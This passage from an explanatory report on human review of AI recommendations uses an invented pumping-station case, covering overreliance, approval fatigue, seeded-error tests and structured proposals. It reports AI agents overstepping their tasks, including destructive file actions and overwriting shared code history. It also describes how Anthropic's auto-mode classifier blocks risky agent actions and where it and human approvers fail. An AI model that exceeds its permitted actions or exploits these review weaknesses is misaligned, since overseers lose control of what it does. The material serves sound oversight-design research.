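Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, contributed two of those three. They used an AI system about as accurate as the participants, so people could not improve just by copying it. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations did not add to this gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

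The split across the 29 tasks is clean enough to raise some doubt. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, presumably knowing each experiment's result, and the tasks differed in many other ways. A stronger test would keep the task the same and change only how hard the explanation is to check.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with a total of 731 people. Participants identified which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. This route crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

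The highlighted route reduced how often people accepted wrong advice in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. The researchers had expected an effect in the medium mazes too, so the theory predicted the direction of the effect better than the maze size at which checking becomes worthwhile.

They then replaced the highlighted route with written directions such as "left, up, right", which gave the same information but required readers to trace each step. These directions were no better than no explanation, whatever the size of the maze. When the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted wrong advice, although only 15 people saw this version. People also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. This supports the earlier point that an operator who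 bears little of the loss has less reason to check.

These experiments are strong evidence that making checking easier can reduce overreliance. But every mistake in the mazes was visible, while an outdated limit looks like a current one unless the software compares it with the station's register of procedures.

A verifiable answer is also not enough if people don't feel a need to verify it. In the 2025 experiment on explanations and sources, an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers even when the same sources were available. Fok and Weld's argument may also be too strict, because an explanation can apparently prompt someone to think again even when it doesn't verify anything. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that people who had misread a radiology report sometimes moved to the right answer after seeing an explanation of an incorrect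 AI prediction.

Fok and Weld also object to calling every accepted error overreliance. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI system 99.999% of the time, following the system is sensible, even when it turns out to be wrong. They would judge reliance by whether the person could expect the AI to do better than she would. The explanation group in the CSIRO experiment accepted 60% of wrong answers, but those errors were more the fault of the display than of the readers, who had no article to consult and believed that a second AI had checked each answer.

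### Passages before prose

The station's requirement sheet already puts the reading and its source on the first screen and keeps longer reasoning one tap away. Several results support that order. People who read passages caught more errors than people who read explanations, and prose made people less likely to open all the evidence.

Showing explanations and search results together doesn't seem to combine their advantages. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in an experiment with 80 crowdworkers. People checked claims faster with explanations than with search results, and about as accurately overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing both was no better than showing search results alone.

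Putting the passage before the explanation is still partly a guess, because the 2025 experiment always listed sources below the explanation, and Irons and colleagues never showed the same person both passages and an explanation. The station could test both orders with its own operators.

Passages also have drawbacks. In the CSIRO experiment, readers took about eight seconds longer per answer with passages than with an explanation, which is trivial in a five-minute review. But readers given passages rejected about 16% of right answers, and the researchers suspect they tended to do so when the passages didn't contain enough to confirm the answer. At the station, each additional percentage point of good advice that operators reject costs 38, so it would be worth including any clause needed to complete the argument.

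A general notice that AI can make mistakes takes less effort to provide but probably does little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review, found weak and mixed evidence for such warnings. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. For example, "This procedure changed yesterday" would give the operator something specific to check. Nearly all the studies it covered measured whether people relied on an answer, but few measured whether they had become sceptical or had checked it. When a warning fails, it is therefore often unclear whether people ignored it or checked the answer and found nothing wrong.

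### Evidence for and against

An assistant could also present the case against its own advice. For the pump, it might say that the bearing has been above the limit in revision 4 for 12 minutes, but that a second sensor reads 84 °C and vibration is steady. Seeing both sides makes people less likely to mistake one for the whole argument. Si and colleagues found that two-sided explanations reduced overreliance, though people still did not do significantly better than with a search engine.

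Pointing out conflicts in the evidence may not be enough to keep people from using an AI's wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues tested an explanation that described which parts of the evidence agreed or disagreed with the claim and how this affected the AI's certainty. People who saw it used wrong verdicts 32% of the time, compared with 39% for those who saw an ordinary explanation, but the researchers found no significant effect of explanation type. Some participants found the conflicting points confusing.

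Listing alternatives doesn't give people evidence against the advice. The radiologists saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, yet they often followed the first one when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a longer list may look complete and discourage people from considering other possibilities. An operator who sees "stop, slow down or switch to standby" might similarly forget to ask whether the sensor is faulty.

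The main drawback of presenting both sides is the extra reading time, which also makes each item harder to check. It can also create false balance, because a model told to argue both sides may produce a weak objection to sound advice. The station can limit both problems by having ordinary software fill in the "against" side, as it could for exceptions in the five-line layout, and leaving that side empty when nothing conflicts with the advice.

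### Making a judgment before seeing the advice

The operator could also look at the readings and record what she would do before the assistant reveals its recommendation. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its output. Another form makes them wait. Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent anchoring, in which a person's judgment shifts towards the first answer she sees.

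In an experiment on nutrition decisions, *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that cognitive forcing also made people accept less of the AI's correct advice. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, so cognitive forcing may do less for an operator inclined to take the quick answer.

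Whether extra caution pays depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose forcing makes operators reject 10 percentage points more of the wrong advice and 10 points more of the right advice. At the station, the additional errors caught are worth 250 per recommendation, but the additional good advice rejected costs 380, and the extra step takes time as well. Leaving that time aside, such general caution breaks even when

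p·L = (1 − p)·M, or p = M / (L + M)

If acting on wrong advice loses 50,000 and rejecting right advice loses 4,000, accepting all advice and rejecting all advice lose the same amount on average when about 7.4% of the advice is wrong. Below that error rate, cognitive forcing is worthwhile only if it makes operators better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than just more reluctant to accept any advice.

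Deciding first can also leave people too attached to their own answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic software improved doctors' accuracy when they saw its suggestions before forming a hypothesis, but helped very little when they saw them afterwards. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people judging hotel reviews also gained nothing from a more accurate system, because they mostly kept their own answers.

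These findings are consistent once the AI's accuracy is taken into account. When people rarely improve on the AI's answer, asking them to commit to their own answer first mostly wastes good advice. But their independent judgment is worth protecting when they have evidence the AI lacks, such as the sound of a bearing grinding. An operator who sees only the same temperature reading as the assistant probably has no such evidence. The station could therefore ask for the operator's judgment first when she has inspected the pump herself, and otherwise show her the reading and the current clause along with the advice.

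## Reviewing the recommendation before it is carried out

An operator who agrees that a pump should stop still has to walk to the panel or press a button, and she may notice a mistake first. In computer networks and online services there may be no such delay, because a language model can propose a repair as a command and software can run it within a second. Engineers call the use of AI to detect, diagnose and repair faults in these systems AIOps, short for artificial intelligence for IT operations. Much of the recent work on how people should review an AI system's proposals before they take effect comes from AIOps and programming assistants.

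### Five levels of automation

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on language models in AIOps and sorted the ways these models help with repairs into five levels. The table applies these levels to an invented case, a web service that slows down after a software update.

| Level | What the model does | What a person can still review |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted questioning | Answers an engineer's questions, such as which servers received the update | The answer, before she decides what to do |
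| Mitigation solution generation | Suggests undoing the update | The suggestion, and then the commands she writes to carry it out |
| Command recommendation | Picks an existing command or script that undoes updates | Whether the script suits the fault and names the right servers |
| Script generation | Writes a new script | Every line, since nobody has run the script before |
| Automatic execution | Writes the script and runs it | Nothing beforehand, unless the designers add a stop |

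At the second level, the engineer reconsiders the recommendation because she has to turn it into commands. From the third level on, a single click can be enough to carry it out, so someone has to design the review as a separate step. Generated scripts are probably the hardest to review, because the reviewer has to understand unfamiliar code while the service is failing.

The levels measure how much of the work the model does, so an organisation also has to consider what an action could damage. An agent that automatically restarts one spare server may do less harm than an assistant that recommends deleting a database.

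Zhang and colleagues found little research on automatic execution and considered its practical effectiveness unproven. The papers they reviewed end in December 2024, but a later survey, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It covers the literature up to August 2026 and identifies 13 operational systems built on language models. Eight only read data and help with diagnosis. The other five propose changes or carry them out within narrow limits, and researchers evaluated four of these in controlled settings, such as an isolated test environment. No study tested the whole process of proposing a change, checking it independently, carrying it out and undoing it.

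### What the reviewer should see

Bilal and colleagues argue that a reviewer needs a fixed bundle of information instead of a chat transcript. The bundle contains the exact change, the conditions that must hold first, the required checks, a plan for trying the change on a small part of the system, the steps for undoing it, and links to the evidence. The pumping station's bundle would also benefit from the expected effect and a list of what nobody has checked.

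Showing the exact change can be difficult. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents causing problems with files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval request gave the user too little information because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. "Run standard shutdown" would be just as uninformative at the station, because the operator needs to see that pump P-3 will stop and pump P-4 will take over.

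A model may fail to detect its own omissions, so ordinary software should compile the list of unchecked items. The software can store the required checks for each type of action and print any that have no result.

Reviewers can read the model's argument for the action last. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a second model, the classifier, reviews proposed actions and blocks risky ones. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the proposed action but none of the agent's prose, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The classifier did worse on a test set of actions that exceeded what users had asked for when the developers included the agent's prose and the results of its tools. Explanations can sway human reviewers similarly.

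The reviewer also needs more choices than yes and no. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that let people attach comments to an action or edit it before approving it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. An operator who refuses to stop the pump may mean "wait until the standby is running" or "this pump isn't faulty". If the assistant records only the refusal, it may soon propose a slightly different way to stop the same pump.

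### Proposals that software can test

A sentence such as "shut down the north pump soon" leaves the control software to guess which pump, how and when. A structured proposal puts the same advice into fixed fields:

- Action: controlled stop
- Target: pump P-3
- Before that: start standby pump P-4 and wait for full pressure
- Latest start: 14:30
- Rule: pump procedure, revision 4, clause 6.2

Software can then test the proposal in three ways. Validation checks the fields against known facts to confirm that P-3 exists, that the shift operator may approve a stop and that the cited revision is in force. A dry run carries out the command up to the last step and reports what would change. A simulation applies the action to a model of the station and predicts the result.

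These tests need to run outside the language model, because a model that has misread a procedure could wrongly report that its advice complies with it.

Network engineers used such tests long before language models. Bilal and colleagues describe Batfish, which builds a model of a network from a proposed configuration so that engineers can check the effects of applying it. VeriFlow sits between the control software and the network's devices and blocks unsafe rules. Typical tests check whether one computer can reach another, whether two parts of the network stay separate, whether traffic passes through a firewall, and whether any traffic loops.

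Testing only the final state can miss a fault that occurs during the change. Suppose router A sends traffic to D through B, and router C sends its own traffic to D through A. An engineer wants C to send traffic straight to D, and A to send its traffic through C. The network works before and after the change, but if A switches first, A and C pass traffic for D back and forth until C switches too. Updating C first avoids the loop. At the station, stopping P-3 before P-4 reaches full pressure could cut the water supply for a minute, even though the arrangements before and after the change are both safe. The proposal therefore has to specify the order, and the simulation has to test each step.

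An action can pass every test and still be wrong. Bilal and colleagues point out that even a sound check covers only the properties in its model, so it can't rule out problems from conditions the model omits, stale evidence, bugs in the checking software or equipment that doesn't respond to commands. The advice based on revision 4 would pass almost every test at the station, since both pumps exist, the standby works and the simulation predicts steady pressure. The simulation can show that stopping the pump would be safe, but it doesn't test whether the pump needs to stop.

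Two different proposals may also pass the same tests. If the station has two standby pumps, starting either one may satisfy every rule, though one feeds a main due for repair. Bilal and colleagues recommend that a system ask for clarification, rather than choose a default, whenever valid proposals would behave differently.

### When an approval should lapse

An approval should cover one exact action and rest on the evidence the reviewer saw. Anthropic found that its classifier often recognised a dangerous action but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one kind of case, the classifier took a user's request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission for the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. Approval of a similar action earlier in the session could also mislead it. Software at the station would make the same mistake if it treated consent to stop P-3 on Monday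 as consent to stop it on Tuesday.

The evidence can also change between approval and execution. In October 2025, a failure of this kind took down part of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with no language model involved. AWS uses automated programs to apply plans that set the addresses other computers use to reach its DynamoDB database. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains that one program applied a new plan, and a second program, which was running slowly, then replaced it with an older plan because its check on that plan was out of date. The first program then deleted the older plan while it was in use, which removed every address for the database in that region. Services that depended on the database also failed.

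InfoQ (2025) quotes a consultant who said the outage lasted about 15 hours. Amazon said that before turning the automation back on, it would fix the timing fault and add protections against applying incorrect plans.

The first lesson for the station is to repeat the check as part of the command. P-4 might need four minutes to reach full pressure after the operator approves the switch, and in that time the bearing could cool or a new revision could come into force. The control software should recheck the bearing temperature and the revision immediately before it stops P-3, and reject the command if either no longer supports the switch.

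The second lesson is that when the station's software finds that an approval is out of date, it should cancel any step that hasn't started and leave the running pumps alone until the operator decides what to do. At AWS, the automatic clean-up caused the final damage. At the station, automatically reversing the steps already taken could stop P-4 while P-3 is also down.

An approval that lapses too easily is also a problem. If any change in the evidence cancelled it, the operator would get the same request again when the temperature rose from 92.0 °C to 92.1 °C, and she would soon stop reading it. It is better to tie the approval to the facts that justify the action, so that it stays valid while the bearing is above the limit, the cited revision is in force and the standby is available. A time limit also covers changes that nobody anticipated.

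### The record for the pump

The table shows the record filled in for the original advice, with invented details. The model proposes the action and cites the rule, and ordinary software supplies everything else.

| Field | What the record contains | What the software's check found |
|---|---|---|
| Action and target | Start standby pump P-4, wait for full pressure, then stop pump P-3 | Both pumps exist and P-4 is available |
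| Readings | P-3 bearing at 92 °C for 12 minutes on sensor T1, at 14:20. Sensor T2 reads 91 °C | Both sensors are working, and they agree |
| Rule | Revision 4, clause 6.2: stop after 10 minutes above 90 °C | Failed. The register lists revision 5 as in force, with a limit of 95 °C |
| Expected effect | Outlet pressure dips for about 40 seconds and then recovers | The simulation stays within the permitted range |
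| Not checked | Vibration, because that sensor has been offline since 13:15, and the cause of the heating | No result |
| How to undo it | Restart P-3, which takes about 15 minutes | An engineer last tested a restart in March |
| When approval lapses | At 14:30, or earlier if the bearing cools below the limit, the procedure changes or P-4 becomes unavailable | The software checks again just before P-3 stops |

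The check in the "Rule" row fails because the revision is outdated. Before the operator has to decide anything, the screen shows the notice from the requirement sheet and offers no button to approve the stop. A summary such as "five of six checks passed" would be dangerous here because the one failure removes the whole reason for the stop.

In the last row, revision 4 is still in force when the operator approves the stop, but revision 5 replaces it while P-4 is starting. The second check would find the change and cancel the stop. Neither check would help if the chief engineer had signed revision 5 but nobody had entered it in the register. The operator might still catch that error if a colleague had told her about the new limit when she came on shift.

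The record is still useful after the stop has failed its check. The operator can see from the "Not checked" row that nobody knows why the bearing is hot or whether it is vibrating, so she can send a technician with a handheld sensor while she watches the temperature.

### Three designs for different kinds of work

*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for operators of a particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory. The ALICE experiment can't record physics data without this detector, so operators often must handle faults quickly and with incomplete information. In its first stage, the assistant would only read measurements, past alarms and documents. Each document would have a period of validity, and experts would remove superseded procedures or mark them as obsolete. Operators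 would see the version and date of every passage used in an answer.

A later stage would add "Quick Commands", such as resetting a particular group of circuit boards. Experts would approve each procedure and its limits in advance. The assistant could then propose a procedure, with its reasons and a preview of the operations, and the operator would have to confirm it. Separate software would check the command against the equipment's current state and block the command if, for instance, another alarm conflicted with it. The design includes most of what the pump record needs, but it is still only a proposal.

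GE Vernova already uses a read-only AI adviser for turbine trips. Such an adviser has no access to the controls and cannot damage equipment directly, but the operator can still follow wrong advice, so the record is still useful.

*Agentic VM* (Arifin, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticVM, a prototype that collects reports of security flaws in an organisation's software, ranks them and recommends fixes. It doesn't apply the fixes itself, and it requires human approval for any action that is destructive or affects live systems. In one test scenario, it reduced 3,983 findings to 82 high-priority ones.

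A person can review 82 items far more carefully than 3,983, but nobody reviews the thousands of decisions the filter made. In the reported tests, AgenticVM kept only flaws with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10. When a report lacked information needed for the score, a trained model predicted the missing values with 89.3% accuracy. A wrong prediction could hide a serious flaw from the reviewer. AgenticVM can send low-confidence predictions to an expert, and an organisation could also have someone read a random sample of the discarded findings.

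In *NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) instead use predicted risk to choose when to ask. Their system helps operators in digital nuclear control rooms follow written procedures. It links each step to the right screen, simulates the operator's thinking to predict workload, and estimates the chance of an error. If the predicted risk passes a threshold, a "safety gate" restricts what the system can do by itself and requires human approval. The researchers tested it on a control room simulator.

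The gate may require a decision from the operator just when the system predicts that she is overloaded. A plant that adopted the gate could send those requests to a second person or switch to a fixed procedure until the workload falls.

| Design | Who carries out the action | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova's turbine assistant | An engineer | In use |
| ALICE assistant, first stage | The operator | Proposed |
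| ALICE Quick Commands | Software, after the operator confirms | Proposed |
| AgenticVM | The organisation's staff, with approval for consequential actions | Prototype, tested on scenarios |
| NuHF-Claw | The operator, who must approve high-risk suggestions | Tested on a simulator |

### Approval out of habit

People who approve requests all day may stop reading them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published that August, puts the figure at 97%.

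A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may be harmless. Based on the station's earlier figures, a careful reviewer who caught 80% of the wrong recommendations would still approve about 91% of all recommendations.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

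At the station, review would be worth 135 per recommendation if operators caught 17% of wrong recommendations, but would lose 165 per recommendation if they caught 5%. Operators who approve out of habit also spend less time on each request and reject fewer correct recommendations, so the real loss would be smaller, but their review would provide almost no protection.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting auto mode as the alternative. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with little to lose, and an operator running her own pumps may well be more careful. Still, users of real systems often skip approval altogether. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved actions that users had set the agent to approve automatically.

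*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) modelled sessions in which each request for approval makes the next approval more likely, and found that making fewer requests helps only if the remaining ones are those that matter. The rate at which people tire was an assumption, and changing it altered which policy performed best.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, shows how a reduction can fail. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group approved or rejected every action. Another first set standing rules for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

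The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the group that used them blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. They then approved most of what they were asked about, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. The station's engineers know their equipment much better than these participants knew their agent, so they could settle more cases in advance. For example, they could set reading a sensor to "allow" and disabling an automatic trip to "never", which would leave the operator fewer requests to judge case by case.

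It may also help to ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each command. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect style or preference, but they suggest that people do read plans. The pump operator could approve the switch from P-3 to P-4 once, and the software could then stop if any step departed from the plan.

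Software can also review the request first. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so blocking every command that either the testers or auto mode refused would have raised the share to just 89.6%. But in tests Anthropic published in March, auto mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

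A general classifier would also be unlikely to catch the pump error, because it flags actions that are destructive or that the user didn't authorise, and stopping an overheating pump looks prudent. The simpler comparison with the register would catch the error.

### Decisions with no time to read

Some faults develop faster than anyone can read a record. The FDA doesn't count a hurried look as an independent review, and EASA allows the explanation to come after the action. The station therefore has to do part of the review before the fault occurs.

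Engineers can approve a procedure in advance, as planned for CERN's Quick Commands. For a sudden loss of pressure, they might permit one response, starting P-4, and specify which readings must be present. During the fault, the operator only has to confirm that the procedure fits the situation, while software checks the readings. Approvals can become outdated, so a new revision of the procedure should suspend the command until an engineer approves it again.

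Before operators use these commands, they need to know them well. They can practise on a simulator, including cases where the assistant proposes the wrong command and the operator should refuse it. A two-line message is enough for an operator who has already learned what the command does and when it can cause harm.

If no prepared response fits, a reversible first step can give the operator more time to check. Suppose a fault leaves her one minute to check the advice to stop P-3. In Lijo's model, if finding an error takes five minutes on average, she has an 18% chance of catching one that is present. If the assistant may slow the pump immediately, without approval, and this gives her eight minutes, her chance rises to 80%. On the station's figures, the increase is worth about 1,540 per recommendation, so slowing the pump is worthwhile if the lost flow and the extra checking time cost less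 than that.

The station has to test whether a step is reversible. Bilal and colleagues would limit the low-risk category to actions with a well-tested way to undo them. Switching visitors to a spare web server that stores no data usually qualifies. Changing which copy of a database is the primary may not, because it can disrupt the order of records or lose some of them. A slowed pump is easy to speed up again, but a hospital at the end of the line may already have lost pressure.

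During a fault, the screen should show what the assistant has done and how to reverse it. The operator and an engineer can go through the full record together once the equipment is safe. If they find that the assistant slowed the pump needlessly three times in a week, they can correct the trigger.

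## Measuring whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations

Every estimate of the value of review at the pumping station has used an invented figure for the share of wrong recommendations that operators catch. The approval log doesn't show the real figure, because an approved mistake looks the same as approved good advice until something breaks. To measure it, the station has to show operators some recommendations known to be wrong, which testers call seeded errors, and count how many they reject.

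High citation recall and precision can't stand in for this test, since both describe the assistant's text and neither involves a reader.

### Building the test

The participants should be shift operators using the screen they will have at work, with the five minutes per recommendation that the requirement sheet allows. Each operator judges a mix of right recommendations and seeded errors, some with the assistant's explanation and some without. The station records whether she accepted each recommendation, how long she took and, if she rejected it, why. The reason is needed because an operator who rejects the advice from revision 4 because she distrusts the sensor hasn't caught the error.

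The station can use these records to calculate how much wrong advice operators accepted, how much right advice they rejected, and how long they took. It has to report the two error rates together, because an operator who rejects all advice never accepts wrong advice.

In *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing judgment about AI output in science, the tester makes a test case by establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified reference copy and introducing one known change. For the pump, two engineers could agree on the right action in a past case, and a tester could then alter only the temperature limit. If the tester also altered the sensor reading, a rejection wouldn't show which error the operator had noticed.

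Some seeded errors turn out to be unusable. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) changed some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, then asked 12 experts to review the ratings. The researchers discarded 8 of the 34 changes, either because experts disagreed about the right rating or because nobody could have spotted the error from the video alone. Keeping those eight could have made the reviewers look worse than they were. An engineer who didn't write the station's cases should therefore try each one before the operators do.

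An operator who has judged one version of a case can't judge another version afresh. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, avoided this problem by making two versions of each of 15 breast imaging cases, one with a right AI risk estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and randomly giving each of 20 radiology residents one version of every case. Junior residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For senior residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. A station that tested only its most experienced operators might therefore miss a similar effect among its junior operators.

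The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience protected people less. Radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. The station could also begin with a run of correct suggestions, since its operators will meet most errors after a long stretch without any.

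Training in AI doesn't make the test unnecessary either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. Half of them could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. After adjustment, the second group's diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The station should therefore also record whether an operator opened the explanation, because the test can't show whether she would have caught an error in text she never read.

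### Five kinds of error to seed

| Kind of error | Example for the pump | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reading | The assistant reports 92 °C, but sensor T1 reads 82 °C | The gauge or the trend for T1 |
| Outdated source | The assistant applies the 90 °C limit from revision 4 | The register, which lists revision 5 |
| Source that does not apply | The cited clause is current but covers another model of pump | The scope of the procedure and the pump's nameplate |
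| Missing exception | The assistant cites the clause that requires a stop but omits the exception for when the standby is out of service | The next clause and the status of the standby |
| Sound reasoning to the wrong action | The reading and the limit justify stopping P-3, but the proposed command stops P-4 | The target of the command |

Some of the errors should lead to a needless stop, and others should lead to running a pump that ought to be stopped, because operators may be much better at catching one kind of error than the other.

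The station's software should block most outdated sources before an operator sees them. To test the whole system, testers can insert errors before the software's checks and count how many get past both the software and the operator. If the software catches 90% and operators catch half of the rest, 5% get through. Testers also need to put some errors directly on the screen, because too few of the others will reach the operators to show much about how well they catch errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI companies that use AI to monitor their own research. It reports that nobody has publicly shared a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

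Seeded errors may differ from the ones the assistant really makes. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which describes a test with 100 errors planted in scientific papers, acknowledges this and adds that some kinds of error may be far more common than others. The station can compare its seeded errors with a log of real ones. For AI-generated work, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests logging whether a person reviewed it, what defects it had, how severe they were, and whether someone found them during review or only later. If the log shows that operators keep approving advice meant for another model of pump, the next test should include more errors of that kind.

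### A score that doesn't reward accepting everything

In the CSIRO experiment, the number of wrong answers people accepted differed greatly even when accuracy was similar. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a balanced verifiability score that avoids this problem. They sort answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly without seeing the justification. For each group, they measure how often raters judge the answers correctly when they see the justification, then average the four results.

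The table applies the score to 1,000 invented recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

| Group | Number | Share judged correctly with the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and misjudged without the justification | 60 | 0.30 |
| Wrong, and judged correctly without it | 40 | 0.90 |
| Right, and misjudged without it | 50 | 0.70 |
| Right, and judged correctly without it | 850 | 0.98 |

The balanced score is (0.30 + 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.98) / 4 = 0.72. Plain accuracy is higher, at 92.2%, because the last group contains most of the recommendations. A reviewer who accepts everything would have a plain accuracy of 90%, only about two points lower, but a balanced score of (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. A reviewer who rejects everything, or who ignores the justification and always repeats their earlier judgment, would also have a balanced score of 0.5.

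The score is less useful for choosing between two displays, because it treats all four groups as equally important. Suppose a second display swaps two of the results, with 0.70 in the first group and 0.30 in the third. Its score is also 0.72, but reviewers using it catch 78% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 54% for the first display. With the station's earlier costs and error rate, review would be worth about 1,630 per recommendation with the second display and 1,115 with the first. The station should therefore use the two error rates to choose a display and the balanced score to find where a justification helps or misleads.

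### What the score revealed about justifications

Zhu and colleagues asked 19 university students to judge answers to competition maths problems, half of which were wrong. The students' plain accuracy was 0.836 when they saw only the answer and 0.809 when they also saw the justification. The difference is about four judgments in 150, so it could easily be chance. The students could work through the problems themselves, so they probably had little need for the justifications. Spitzer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists, so the students' result may not apply to other tasks.

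For the rest of the study, three small language models rated answers from seven models on five sets of questions. The more accurate models generally did not have higher balanced scores. On grade-school maths, for example, DeepSeek-V3 answered 95.9% of questions correctly and had a balanced score of 0.569, while the much smaller OLMo2-7B answered 75.4% correctly and scored 0.760. One exception was Llama4-Maverick, which was among the more accurate models on competition maths and had the highest balanced score there.

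This comparison is weaker than it looks. Each set had 200 questions, and DeepSeek-V3 got only about eight of the grade-school maths questions wrong, so its result for wrong answers there depends on a few mistakes divided between two groups. An accurate model's remaining mistakes may also be subtler, so raters could miss more of them even if its justifications were no more persuasive.

Preference training, which teaches a model to write answers that raters prefer, made some errors harder to spot. Raters misjudged some of Tulu3.1-8B's wrong grade-school answers when they saw no justification. With a justification, they caught 71.7% of those answers before the model's preference training and 60.2% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent writing made the wrong answers more convincing. But the training also cut the share of wrong answers from 34% to 18%, so fewer errors may have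 got past the raters.

The researchers then tried to improve the justifications without changing the answers. Rewriting the justifications as numbered steps, in a formal style or in simpler language did not reliably help, and on grade-school maths all three styles lowered the score for every model tested. Making the least confident answers sound uncertain barely helped either, because the models were often confident in wrong answers.

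Adding outside information worked better. For maths, a model compared the justification with other answers to the same question and pointed out inconsistencies, which raised the score by 0.024 to 0.083. That method did not reliably help with factual questions. For those, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the false ones, which raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086. The nearest equivalent at the station is the comparison with the register of procedures. An operator given a clearer version of the advice from revision 4 would still not know about revision 5.

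The study used language models as raters, which limits what the station can learn from it. The models agreed moderately with the students, with a kappa of about 0.5. They also reasoned in writing when they saw only the answer but gave an immediate verdict when they saw the justification, so the two conditions differed in more than the justification. They may also be poor substitutes for operators when the error is a missing exception. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that language models were especially weak at noticing omissions from clinical notes. It cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, but only a quarter to a third of each.

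The questions came from standard benchmarks and had known answers, and nobody had to run equipment while answering them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes controlled studies of oversight in general for mostly using artificial checking tasks and indirect measures.

### How many errors to seed

As with the sample of citations, operators who catch every seeded error may still miss some wrong recommendations. If they miss a share m of wrong recommendations, the chance that they catch all n seeded errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. With m at 10% and n at 30, that chance is about 4%, so catching all 30 is good evidence only that the miss rate is below about 10%.

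| Seeded errors, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |

Thirty errors spread evenly over the five kinds leave only six of each. Even if operators caught all six missing exceptions, their true miss rate for that kind of error could still be more than a third.

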